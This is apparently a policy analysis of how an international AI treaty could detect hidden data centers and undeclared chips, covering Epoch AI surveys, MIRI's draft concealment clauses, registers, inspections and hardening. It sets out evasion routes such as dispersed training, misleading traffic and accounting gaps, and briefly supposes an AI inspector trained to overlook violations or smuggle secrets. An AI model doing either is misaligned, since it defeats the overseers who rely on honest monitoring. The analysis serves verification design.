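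Many of the chips in the total were not yet running. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter, estimates that by the end of 2025 about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold and 16 million were in operation.

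On the other hand, a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Sales records might show that a company bought 500,000 chips but not which buildings they went to. The amount hidden could therefore be much smaller than the untraced remainder or, in principle, larger.

Smuggling is better evidence that some owners keep chips unrecorded. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none of them came from the largest customers' recorded purchases, so they are probably among the untraced chips. But the buyers were avoiding American export controls, and they may have installed the chips in ordinary data centers that a satellite could find.

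Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because it leaves out chips with known owners and because the sales estimates are too uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread of 1.4 million. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.5 percent of the world total.

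Better records would help most with chips that have not been made yet. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, verifiers would only have to search for chips made before the tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because few companies make the chips and the machines needed to produce them.

### Human sources

Construction workers, engineers, suppliers and former employees may know about a site that looks ordinary from above. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and tracking where AI researchers work. These methods are also less effective for smaller sites, because those sites have fewer workers and appear in fewer documents.

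A person inside a project can explain its purpose, which a photograph cannot show. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because technical collection will be cheap and disinformation plentiful. The article is about espionage as a whole, and no public record shows how well human sources can find hidden data centers.

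Reports from informants are also hard to use in a dispute. Perry's worry that a complaint reveals how a government knows something is more serious here, because the other side may arrest the informant. A government might use the report only to decide where to point a satellite, and then complain about what its images show.

### Epoch AI's survey of sites

Epoch AI's database shows how much outsiders can find by combining these methods. In November 2025 it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15 percent figure in July 2026, but applied it to the later world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world total. On December 3, 2026,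 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

In late November the survey included 96 sites whose computing equipment could together draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts.

The missing half probably consists mostly of sites that Epoch AI has not studied, rather than sites that someone has hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. Coverage roughly tripled in ten months as Epoch AI expanded its search, which suggests that much of the earlier gap came from an incomplete search.

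Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and company statements are relatively easy to find, but the method can work elsewhere. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated its capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, or somewhat less than 80,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think a deliberately hidden site of that size might escape notice. But this site was not hidden, so finding it is little evidence of how well the method would work against concealment.

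### What the chips are computing

Even a complete map of the world's data centers would not show what their chips were doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of computing power and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100 chips. It lists the AI laboratory Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative".

Company-wide totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. Outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. If they can't tell which part of a company uses a chip, they are unlikely to know whether the chip is training a new model or running an existing one.

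A site's power use and heat show only roughly how busy it is. Training a large model creates distinctive traffic between the chips, but that traffic stays on the site's internal network. Someone who hacked into the network, an informant on the staff, or a visiting inspector might learn more.

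## What would count as concealing an AI site

No government has negotiated a concealment rule for AI, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included one in a model treaty it published in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². States would have to keep every group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site.

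The drafters offer the text as an illustration and concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist yet. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters call themselves "not well-versed in international law". Some gaps in the wording are therefore probably oversights, but a state with something to hide could still exploit them.

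### Two clauses against hiding

Article X of the draft agreement repeats the ABM Treaty's promises on non-interference and deliberate concealment almost word for word. It omits the 1972 treaty's exemption for construction practices then in use, SALT II's definition of deliberate concealment, and START I's allowance for shelters. The drafters' commentary discusses precedents for the non-interference duty but does not explain why they dropped the construction exemption.

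Without the exemption, what the clause bans depends largely on how "deliberate" is read. If it covers anything built on purpose that happens to block a view, the roof of every data center breaks the rule. The drafters cannot have meant this, because they would let large data centers stay where they are. Their clause works only if "deliberate" means intended to hinder verification, as in SALT II, so adding that definition would be the simplest fix.

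The concealment clause also leaves a gap because it binds states, while most data centers belong to companies. This did not matter in 1972, when the governments that signed the treaties also owned the missiles. But if a company disguises its cooling equipment on its own initiative, its government can say that the state itself concealed nothing. The draft's article on training avoids this problem by having each state promise not to conduct forbidden runs or let anyone in its jurisdiction conduct them. The concealment clause needs a similar promise about companies.

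Under a separate rule in Article V(3), states may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid declaring them or to bring a group of chips below the threshold. This rule does not mention national technical means, so it also covers hiding chips from inspectors, registers and sales records. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking that data centers have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Article V(3) covers such a room, but Article X probably does not, because a satellite could not see through the roof of a declared building anyway.

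An accuser under Article V(3) has to show that the other side moved or hid chips in order to evade the rules. The article also applies only to chips. A government that declared all its chips but masked their heat to disguise a forbidden training run would not break Article V(3), but it would break Article X if the masking hindered a rival's thermal cameras.

### Is a firewall concealment?

The 1972 treaties did not define national technical means, but the MIRI draft lists them, including "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal)" and other remote-sensing capabilities. Signals collection means intercepting communications and other transmissions, and "cyber" presumably means getting into computers and networks. Hacking is attractive because it might reveal what a data center is computing, which a satellite cannot do. But hacking and some surveillance flights can involve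 entering the other state's territory, which the older idea of national technical means excluded.

The wider definition also widens the duties that depend on it. Suppose the concealment clause is extended to companies, and a cloud company encrypts all data passing between its buildings and its customers. The encryption deliberately hides the content and impedes signals collection that might have revealed a forbidden training run. It differs from concealment only in the company's motive, which is to keep out thieves and competitors.

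That may be enough to protect the company, but it works less well for a government. A government that encrypts its traffic to keep out Chinese intelligence does intend to hinder Chinese signals collection. If China uses the same intercepts for espionage and for checking the treaty, the government cannot hinder one without hindering the other. The dispute over missile telemetry was easier in one respect, because it concerned a few test flights a year, whereas encryption now protects bank transfers, medical records and nearly everything else companies send over the internet.

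A firewall, which blocks unauthorized connections to a network, might seem to breach both the duty not to conceal and the duty not to interfere. It keeps information from a rival's hackers and stops their tools from working. The case for interference is weaker, because a firewall sits on its owner's network and, unlike a jammer, does nothing to equipment elsewhere.

Deleting spyware is a harder case. If security staff at an American data center find a Chinese program on their servers and remove it, they have destroyed a Chinese sensor. Under the draft's definition, China could compare this to blinding a satellite.

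The best answer to that charge is that the draft, in wording borrowed from 1972, protects national technical means only when states use them consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". But scholars disagree about what those principles allow. Lubin (2020), in *The Liberty to Spy*, describes some who consider peacetime espionage unlawful, others who consider it lawful, and others who think international law doesn't address it. A newer group judges each method separately. It generally accepts remote collection, such as satellite photography or the interception of messages that cross the spying state's own networks, but rejects unauthorized spying on another state's territory. Terry, in *Don't Do as I Do*, concludes that large-scale hacks like those the United States has suffered are unlawful and can violate territorial sovereignty. If so, the draft would not protect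 spyware planted in such a hack, and the security staff could delete it.

Lubin objects that the newer group ignores how widely states spy on each other's territory. The draft treaty also leaves unsettled whether signing it would authorize hacking. Even scholars who reject intrusion accept collection that the target state has authorized, and listing "cyber" among the permitted means could be that authorization. China could say that the United States consented to hacking when it signed. The United States could reply that the definition covers only means used consistently with the agreement, which requires respect for international law.

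The simplest solution is to remove "cyber" from the definition. States would still hack each other, but the treaty would not protect the hacking, and targets could defend themselves without breaching the treaty. Verifiers would lose little, because no sensible government would leave its data centers open to a rival's hackers just because a treaty required it. Criminals could also use those openings to steal the models stored there.

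Signals collection could stay in the definition if the treaty expressly permitted encryption, firewalls and the removal of unauthorized software. The treaty should not permit traffic generated to mislead. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) mentions misleading traffic as one way to disguise a network of small sites training a model together. Ordinary businesses have much less need for fake traffic than for encryption, though some security systems use it.

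A narrower definition might also attract more signatories. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some states negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s argued that national technical means should not be authorized for verifying compliance. The final treaty recognized them anyway. States without strong intelligence agencies would presumably object more if the list included hacking.

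### Five hard cases

The SALT elements help classify practices that are less clear-cut than covering a missile with a net. The clauses suggested below are illustrations, and no existing draft contains them.

| Practice | Element that decides it | Clause that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Burying a data center for protection | Deliberate: did the owner intend to hinder verification? | A buried site is not concealed if its owner declares it before digging and leaves its cooling equipment, power supply and entrances in view. |
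| Generating power on site | National technical means: a utility's records are not a sensor | Owners report every power plant that supplies a data center and do not disguise it. |
| Owning chips through shell companies | National technical means: a satellite cannot see ownership | The register names the person or government that ultimately controls each group of chips. |
| Mixing AI chips with ordinary servers | Deliberate: is this normal business or a disguise? | Operators keep AI chips in marked rooms and meter their power separately. |
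| Keeping chip numbers secret | Concealment: silence hides nothing from a sensor | Companies may withhold chip numbers from the public but not from the treaty's technical body. |

Suppose a company puts 50,000 H100-equivalents in an old mine because its government fears air attacks. The rock hides the chips, but they would not be visible to satellites in an ordinary building either. About 50 megawatts of heat still has to leave the mine, so the cooling equipment remains a clue unless the owner hides that too. Disguised vents or buried power lines would be much better evidence of concealment than the mine itself, although Scher and colleagues expect that satellite images would show the digging for the power lines.

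The company may want to protect the site while the government wants to hide it, and the SALT texts did not say how to treat mixed motives. The suggested clause avoids this problem because it depends only on what the owner declared and left visible. It could also apply to underwater data centers, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as hard to find from imagery. It does not settle whether a treaty should let states harden AI sites at all.

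**On-site power.** A data center with its own gas turbines may never appear in a utility's records, which are a useful check. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data easier to share than most intelligence, and they suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure none has become a data center. But failing to create a record doesn't hide anything from a satellite, and the turbines are hot and usually visible. Putting them inside a fake warehouse would be concealment. If "cyber" stays in the definition, a rival could make the odd complaint that on-site power deprived it of records it might have hacked.

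**Shell companies.** A shell company can hide who owns a site even when satellites can find the building. Nobody doubted who owned a Soviet silo, so there was no reason for the 1972 rule to cover ownership. The draft's register covers the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, but not their owner.

The draft counts chips in the same place as one group, regardless of which company owns them on paper. A company that puts 64 H100-equivalents in one building must therefore declare them even if it assigns 16 to each of four subsidiaries. If the subsidiaries keep their chips in four different towns, common ownership may be the best clue that the company split up one cluster. The ban on reassigning chips covers such a split, but a verifier would need to know who controls the subsidiaries to prove it.

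Companies often install AI chips alongside ordinary servers, so the practice alone is poor evidence of a wish to hide the chips, though it can still hide many of them. If the owner of a cloud data center that draws 50 megawatts replaced 5 megawatts of ordinary servers with about 5,000 H100-equivalents, the site's total power use and heat would hardly change. Under the assumptions in the draft's tables, those chips could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days.

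*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests separate buildings for AI, because measuring a whole site's power draw would not work for monitoring if the site also ran power-hungry non-AI tasks. The MIRI draft says only that states "aim to avoid" mixing the two, and its commentary accepts that separation might cause more trouble than it saves. Separate rooms and meters would be cheaper than separate buildings, though someone would have to check the meters.

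**Chip numbers.** A company that refuses to tell journalists how many chips it has is practicing ordinary secrecy. It needs no exemption from the concealment rule, because that rule does not require disclosure. The draft's register does require disclosure to the coalition, so giving the coalition a false number would breach the duty to declare.

Companies have reason to worry about who would see their figures. The coalition's technical body must protect commercial secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so each government would see figures from the other country's companies. Such fears have damaged verification before. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared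 losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would spare many companies from inspection but make smaller clusters easier to hide.

### Exemptions for ordinary practice

Copying the 1972 exemption for current practices would not work well for data centers. Shipyards had built submarines in the same halls for years, but data center designs change quickly, and new types of cooling would fall outside the exemption soon after signature. The exemption might also protect existing concealment. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, and the people who hold them have concealed them from the start.

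A treaty would be safer if it exempted measures by their function, as START I did with shelters against the weather. It could exempt roofs, fences, weather protection, encryption and protection against theft, but only at declared sites or for owners with too few chips to declare. An undeclared site above the threshold already violates the treaty, so it has no lawful activity that needs an exemption.

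A treaty could ban some covers whatever their purpose, as SALT II banned silo shelters that impeded verification. Covers that hide a data center's cooling units, backup generators or substations are good candidates. The old objection to detailed lists, that they reveal which signals a verifier relies on, is weaker here because Epoch AI already publishes how it uses these features to find data centers. States would still want to keep the general ban on deliberate concealment for measures that defeat their secret sensors.

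National security sites are the most dangerous exception. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, since an intelligence agency may have a large computing center unrelated to AI. This is probably necessary to get governments to sign, but it also gives them an obvious place to hide a forbidden project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities, where inspections are more likely to expose other secrets. A security exemption should limit what inspectors see inside a site, but the state should at least have to declare that the site exists.

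### Why the line is at 16 chips

The drafters chose 16 H100-equivalents so that an undeclared group of chips would take a very long time to reach the banned level of training. They assumed that the chips use an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and run at half their peak speed. Sixteen of them then complete

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

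They reach the level at which the coalition starts to supervise training in

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about 7.3 days. The ban begins at 100 times as many operations, which would take about 730 days, or two years. The drafters call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak in the slower 16-bit format, the two figures would be about 18 days and five years.

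The threshold gives less protection against further training of existing models. The draft bans such training above 10²³ operations, but an owner could exceed that limit in about 73 days using 16 chips that nobody had to declare.

A lower threshold would affect more people and be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists rarely own that many. MIRI's *Summary* compares the threshold to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues think that sites with fewer than 100 chips may already be quite hard to find, but they leave open the possibility of lowering the threshold to 8 H100-equivalents. According to the website's *Article II*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes that limit as clearly safe.

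Verifiers would therefore have to enforce the threshold for clusters so small that satellites are almost useless. The draft's timetable reflects this, since Article V gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every group of chips above the threshold, but an appendix expects the search for groups of 16 to 100 to continue for two years. If a small cluster turns up after a year, the state can plausibly say it overlooked the cluster rather than hid it.

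### Dispersal without concealment

A state could also split a large number of chips among sites that are each too small to declare. One hundred sites with 16 H100-equivalents each would have 1,600 in total. If the chips worked together as efficiently as they would in one building, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, compared with two years for a single site. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down, but the arrangement might still be useful.

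The concealment rule would not stop an owner from using 100 small sites, each legal on its own. No site has a net or a false roof, and the owner could publish all 100 addresses. SALT did not have this problem because every launcher counted toward the limit, however far it was from the next one. A rule that exempts small groups needs a second rule for adding them up.

Besides banning the splitting of clusters, the draft forbids states to rotate small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Its definition of a cluster includes chips in one place, chips that work together over a network, and machines whose combined connections exceed 25 gigabits a second, faster than nearly any home internet service. The technical body can also order a state to consolidate its chips into fewer monitored facilities. That power may be easier to use than the ban on splitting because it does not depend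 on why the state spread its chips out.

These rules must not cover ordinary owners. Suppose a hospital group has 50 hospitals, each with 8 H100-equivalents for reading scans. The group has 400 in total, but it has nothing to declare because its machines do not work together and it has not split up a cluster. If it later connects them to train one model, they become a cluster, even though no chip has moved.

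A verifier would have difficulty noticing that change. MIRI concedes that the first version of the definition already banned such networks but was hard to enforce, because an owner caught with one small site could deny that it belonged to anything larger. In April 2026 it announced an additional limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per undeclared group, the amount in 16 H100s. Slower chips can carry a lot of memory, so a limit on computing speed alone allowed larger groups of them.

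MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training an advanced model on dispersed chips and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks. The direction of the effect is plausible, since more sites mean more purchases, technicians and potential informants. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* likewise recommends combining limits on computing and memory with chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

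### Other drafts

An older proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also limit training, initially to 10²⁴ operations, but it does not ban concealment. Article V would require states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware. The reporting procedure must also allow for the detection of secret facilities. The text does not mention national technical means or forbid interference with them.

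A state that hid a large data center would still break the duty to report it, but one that reported the site and then covered its cooling equipment would probably not break any rule, and its rivals would have no specific right to object to the cover. The text also neither bans splitting clusters nor defines a large concentration, so an owner could spread chips over many buildings and deny that any of them counted as one.

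The sister version of the MIRI treaty uses the same concealment wording and also has no exemption for current practices, but it lacks the memory limit. The website's *Article X* lets a majority of the treaty's executive council approve a challenge inspection, whereas the MIRI paper requires consensus on a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Under the paper's rule, either country could veto an inspection of its own suspected site.

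## Proposals for declared, inspectable and unhardened sites

A state could obey a ban on concealment and still leave its data centers undeclared, refuse inspections and harden the sites by building them under a mountain. Proposals for controlling AI therefore include further commitments. The MIRI draft would require states to declare their sites and admit inspectors. Some writers also want the sites left unhardened, so that rivals could disable them if the owner broke an agreement. This is a separate commitment, because a state could declare a bunker and admit inspectors while keeping it protected from attack.

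### The register

Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every group of AI chips above the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and send a register to the coalition's technical body. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days. In the meantime, it could not move AI chips, even within its own borders, without giving 14 days' notice and getting the technical body's approval. In an emergency, it could move them first and report afterward. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, since someone might otherwise write them off as scrap and repair them later.

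Most chips would stay where they are. Owners of sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could keep running them in place, with monitoring equipment installed. Owners of groups below 1,000 would have to move their chips to a larger facility, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft is less clear about sites in between. Governments could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. The drafters suggest that the US government could also use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

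Under the timetable, authorities would start with the largest sites, monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. This order makes sense because, on the drafters' assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform the banned 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, while a group of 100 would need about 117 days. The drafters admit that a staged start might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

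Even for fairly small groups, the reporting intervals are long compared with training times. The same assumptions imply that a banned run takes about 11,700 H100-days of work, so the number of H100s that could finish one between two updates is

11,700 ÷ 90 = 130.

Seventeen ordinary AI servers could hold 130 chips. Updating the register more often would not help much, because a state that leaves those chips off in January can leave them off again in April. The register is mainly useful because inspectors can compare it with sales records and with what they find on site.

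The register could also serve as a target list. The drafters cite START I as a precedent, since the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a classified agreement, but each side's satellites had already found the other's silos. Public researchers have likewise found many of the largest data centers, so the register would reveal much more about smaller sites than about those. Because the technical body shares everything with Washington and Beijing, every other member would be telling both governments where its computing is located.

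### Monitoring inside the building

Under the MIRI draft, states would accept continuous monitoring at every declared site. The technical body would choose the methods, which might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, and features on the chips. Operators might also have to declare what their chips were doing, and the technical body could check these declarations by rerunning some of the work. If the body still could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. In the SALT disputes, by contrast, the accused party usually got the benefit of the doubt.

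Inspectors would need to be able to reach the sites. The draft suggests, for example, that a team should be able to get to any declared group of chips within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. This requirement is loose, since a team driving at 80 kilometers an hour could cover 960 kilometers in that time. Even a site deep in a desert would usually qualify.

The INF Treaty's inspectors kept permanent watch at the gates of missile plants, where they could weigh trucks and sometimes X-ray them, but they could not go inside. A similar arrangement would catch someone removing chips from a data center. Inspectors would learn much less about a training run, because the trained model can leave the building over a cable or on a pocket-sized drive. The draft has a closer precedent in American nuclear power, where the regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial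 plant.

One fairly simple control is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections than running one, so chips with slow connections could still run models for customers but would be poor at training them. Inspectors could easily check such a limit, but it would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

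*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, divides the inspectors' task between declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that the operator produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and that the models, data and code meet the rules. For undeclared computing, they have to confirm that known data centers are not doing undeclared work and that nobody is hiding sites or large, scattered collections of chips.

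Extra work at a known site is easy to overlook. Suppose inspectors review a declared site with 10,000 H100s over 30 days. The chips had

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million

chip-hours available. The operator's declared jobs account for 6.5 million, and it says the chips were idle or under repair for the rest. If they were in fact training at 40 percent of their peak speed, the missing 0.7 million chip-hours come to

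700,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁴ operations,

which is the MIRI draft's limit for a whole training run. An error of slightly less than 10 percent in the accounts could therefore hide a complete violation. At a site ten times as large, an error of 1 percent would be enough. Power meters could help, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, but the meters and the estimates based on them would have to be very accurate.

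Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Another puts taps on the cables between chips, and a third combines sensors, such as power meters, with partial reruns of declared work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The proposal uses satellite images only as a supplement.

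None of the layers is both ready and reliable. People will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until engineers solve many problems, including how to detect code written to fool the reruns. States could set up the human layers much sooner, but the paper rates their effectiveness as unclear. The paper also covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 percent of their peak would complete about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the MIRI limit, so a treaty with that limit would need checks that also work on smaller jobs.

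### Checking without seeing

Monitoring this close could expose trade secrets, customers' data and military work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, look for ways to verify what a data center has computed without giving the verifier the data. They assume verification will be hard because developers may be able to train large models across many small sites, better algorithms may make small amounts of computing more dangerous, and a treaty may have to cover AI that armies and intelligence agencies use in secret.

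The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file so that nobody can read the file from the string or produce a different file that matches it. As a data center runs, trusted hardware issues commitments for the code, the data and the resulting model, and the verifier keeps copies. Later, the operator sends the files to a neutral data center that both countries have built and secured together and that neither can read data from. The machines there confirm that the files match the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The verifier can keep its tests secret so that the operator cannot prepare a model to pass them.

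Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the commitments. Alternatively, engineers could install hardware in a site's network to record all traffic. Both methods require inspectors to examine the hardware and then watch it continuously, because a chip or cable outside the system produces no commitments. The neutral data center would also be a major target for spies, since both countries would send it their most sensitive files.

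Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute but could after about five years of serious effort. They consider human sources too unreliable to verify an agreement on their own, but useful because states can put them in place quickly. Baker's team is less skeptical of human sources, though it also doubts how well they work. An agreement signed in the next year or two would have to depend on these sources anyway.

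*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests using an AI system as the inspector. It would read the code and commands at a site and report only whether the site was creating a dangerous new model. Unlike a human inspector, who might remember or leak what they saw, the AI could be kept at the site or erased. The paper calls the idea speculative. Both countries would have to trust the same AI, and each would suspect the other of having trained it to overlook something or to smuggle secrets out in its reports.

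### Who can block a challenge inspection

On-site monitoring covers only declared sites. The MIRI draft provides challenge inspections for everything else. Any member could request one if it had credible information about dangerous AI activity. Once the executive council approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. During that time, officials from a member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

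For a large site, 24 hours is short enough that nobody could remove the servers unnoticed. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 10,000 chips weigh more than 160 metric tons. But three servers are enough to exceed the 16-chip threshold, and they would fit in a van. A well-informed owner would move them before the council voted. The draft's ordinary dispute procedure could give even more warning, because the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The owner could delete files even faster than moving servers. A challenge inspection is therefore much better at finding a hidden data center than at proving what it computed.

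The limit of 20 inspections a year would prevent harassment, but it would also keep inspectors from searching a country building by building. If a satellite survey produced 1,000 false leads, checking them all at that rate would take 50 years. Verifiers would first have to narrow the list with electricity records, informants and the host country's police.

The larger problem is the council's consensus rule, which gives its two initial members, the United States and China, a veto over inspections of their own sites. The host must also approve the members of the inspection team, although lists agreed in advance should make that harder to abuse. The same rule applies when the council decides whether someone has violated the agreement. Countries outside the council have no veto, so the United States and China could together send inspectors to France, but France could not get inspectors into either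 country without that country's consent.

The drafters say they modeled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their rule is the reverse of the convention's, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The MIRI council has only two members, so it could not copy this directly. If the accused country lost its vote, the accuser alone would decide. That might still be better than a veto, since both countries would have the same right and the limit of 20 would keep either from overusing it.

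A veto could make the situation more dangerous. Article XII of the draft lets a state take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, if it has credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence. The state should try other measures first when time allows, but it does not need the council's permission, and the council reviews the action only afterward. If China refused an inspection, officials in Washington would probably treat the refusal as further evidence of guilt. They might be wrong, as American analysts were about unfamiliar Soviet silos, though those analysts had about four years to find out that the silos housed launch crews. Inspections are supposed to settle such suspicions before anyone acts on them, but the draft lets the two most important members refuse inspections.

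### Why some want the sites vulnerable

Scher and colleagues want states to put their chips in fewer places, partly because this makes the chips easier to monitor. They note that it also makes them easier for rivals to disable. A state has less reason to start a forbidden project if it knows that others can shut down its chips before it finishes. The drafters also worry about breakout, because a country that already has large data centers could leave the agreement and start training almost at once, whereas one without them might need a decade to build the necessary industry.

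Vulnerability is central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. They argue that a state about to dominate others through AI, or to lose control of it, would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would act first. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The argument clearly depends on sites that rivals can find, understand and damage, though whether the threat of such action would keep the peace is a wider debate.

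Hendrycks and colleagues call for transparency because a government that cannot tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service might attack both. The owner of the chatbot service therefore benefits from letting inspectors in. The threat of sabotage also gives rivals leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the arrangement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

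They also want large data centers built far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not kill many people. The MIRI drafters considered such a rule but left it out because they thought states could probably shut down a data center without much harm to people nearby, and because many data centers are already near cities. In an appendix, however, they expect that some may eventually have to move. A strict rule would be expensive, since it would apply to existing sites such as Colossus 2 in Memphis.

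Putting data centers in remote places protects neighbors but does little for customers. If a remote site runs hospital records as well as a training project, an attack on the project can also take the records offline. Putting large training runs in separate buildings would help more, and would also make them easier to inspect. Governments can more easily order an attack that is unlikely to kill anyone, so remote siting strengthens the threat of attack but may also make an attack more likely.

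### No draft clause against hardening

None of the MIRI draft's 15 articles forbids hardening. A state could put its chips under 100 meters of granite, declare the site, admit inspectors every day and still comply with the agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closer to a ban by recommending "formal understandings" that states will not fortify their data centers, but it offers no treaty text, does not define fortification and does not explain how to verify compliance.

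Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fortification would work. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It would be difficult to cool and very hard to expand later. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in afterward. They still want an understanding on fortification, because even a rumor of it could alarm a rival.

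Their estimates concern the world's largest AI projects, and smaller sites are much easier to harden. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in an existing mine and, on the MIRI drafters' assumptions, reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. A lower treaty limit on training makes a small bunker more attractive to a cheat and weakens the case for relying on cost instead of a rule.

The comparison with the ABM Treaty is also weaker than it looks. That treaty limited interceptor missiles, which are active defenses, and allowed each side to put 100 of them around a field of ICBM silos. Neither it nor later treaties stopped either side from hardening the silos. Cold War stability is usually attributed to exposed populations and weapons that could survive an attack, whereas a hardening ban would deliberately keep the AI project itself exposed. States that wanted to copy the ABM Treaty more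 closely would limit air defenses around data centers. They would probably need such a limit anyway, because a ban on thick roofs achieves less if the owner can surround the building with missile batteries.

A usable clause would have to set measurable limits on construction. It might cap the thickness of concrete or earth above the chips, with exceptions where earthquake or storm codes require more, and set a deadline for moving chips already in mines or bunkers. Inspectors could check compliance with these limits far more easily than they could check a training run, and satellite images could show digging.

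A narrower ban could let owners protect the chips but require them to leave the cooling equipment and power connections exposed. Even a buried data center needs cooling and power, and *Superintelligence Strategy* lists cooling systems and power plants among the targets for sabotage. A rival could then stop the computing without destroying hardware worth billions of dollars. But the owner could repair the damage, perhaps quickly if it had stored spare parts.

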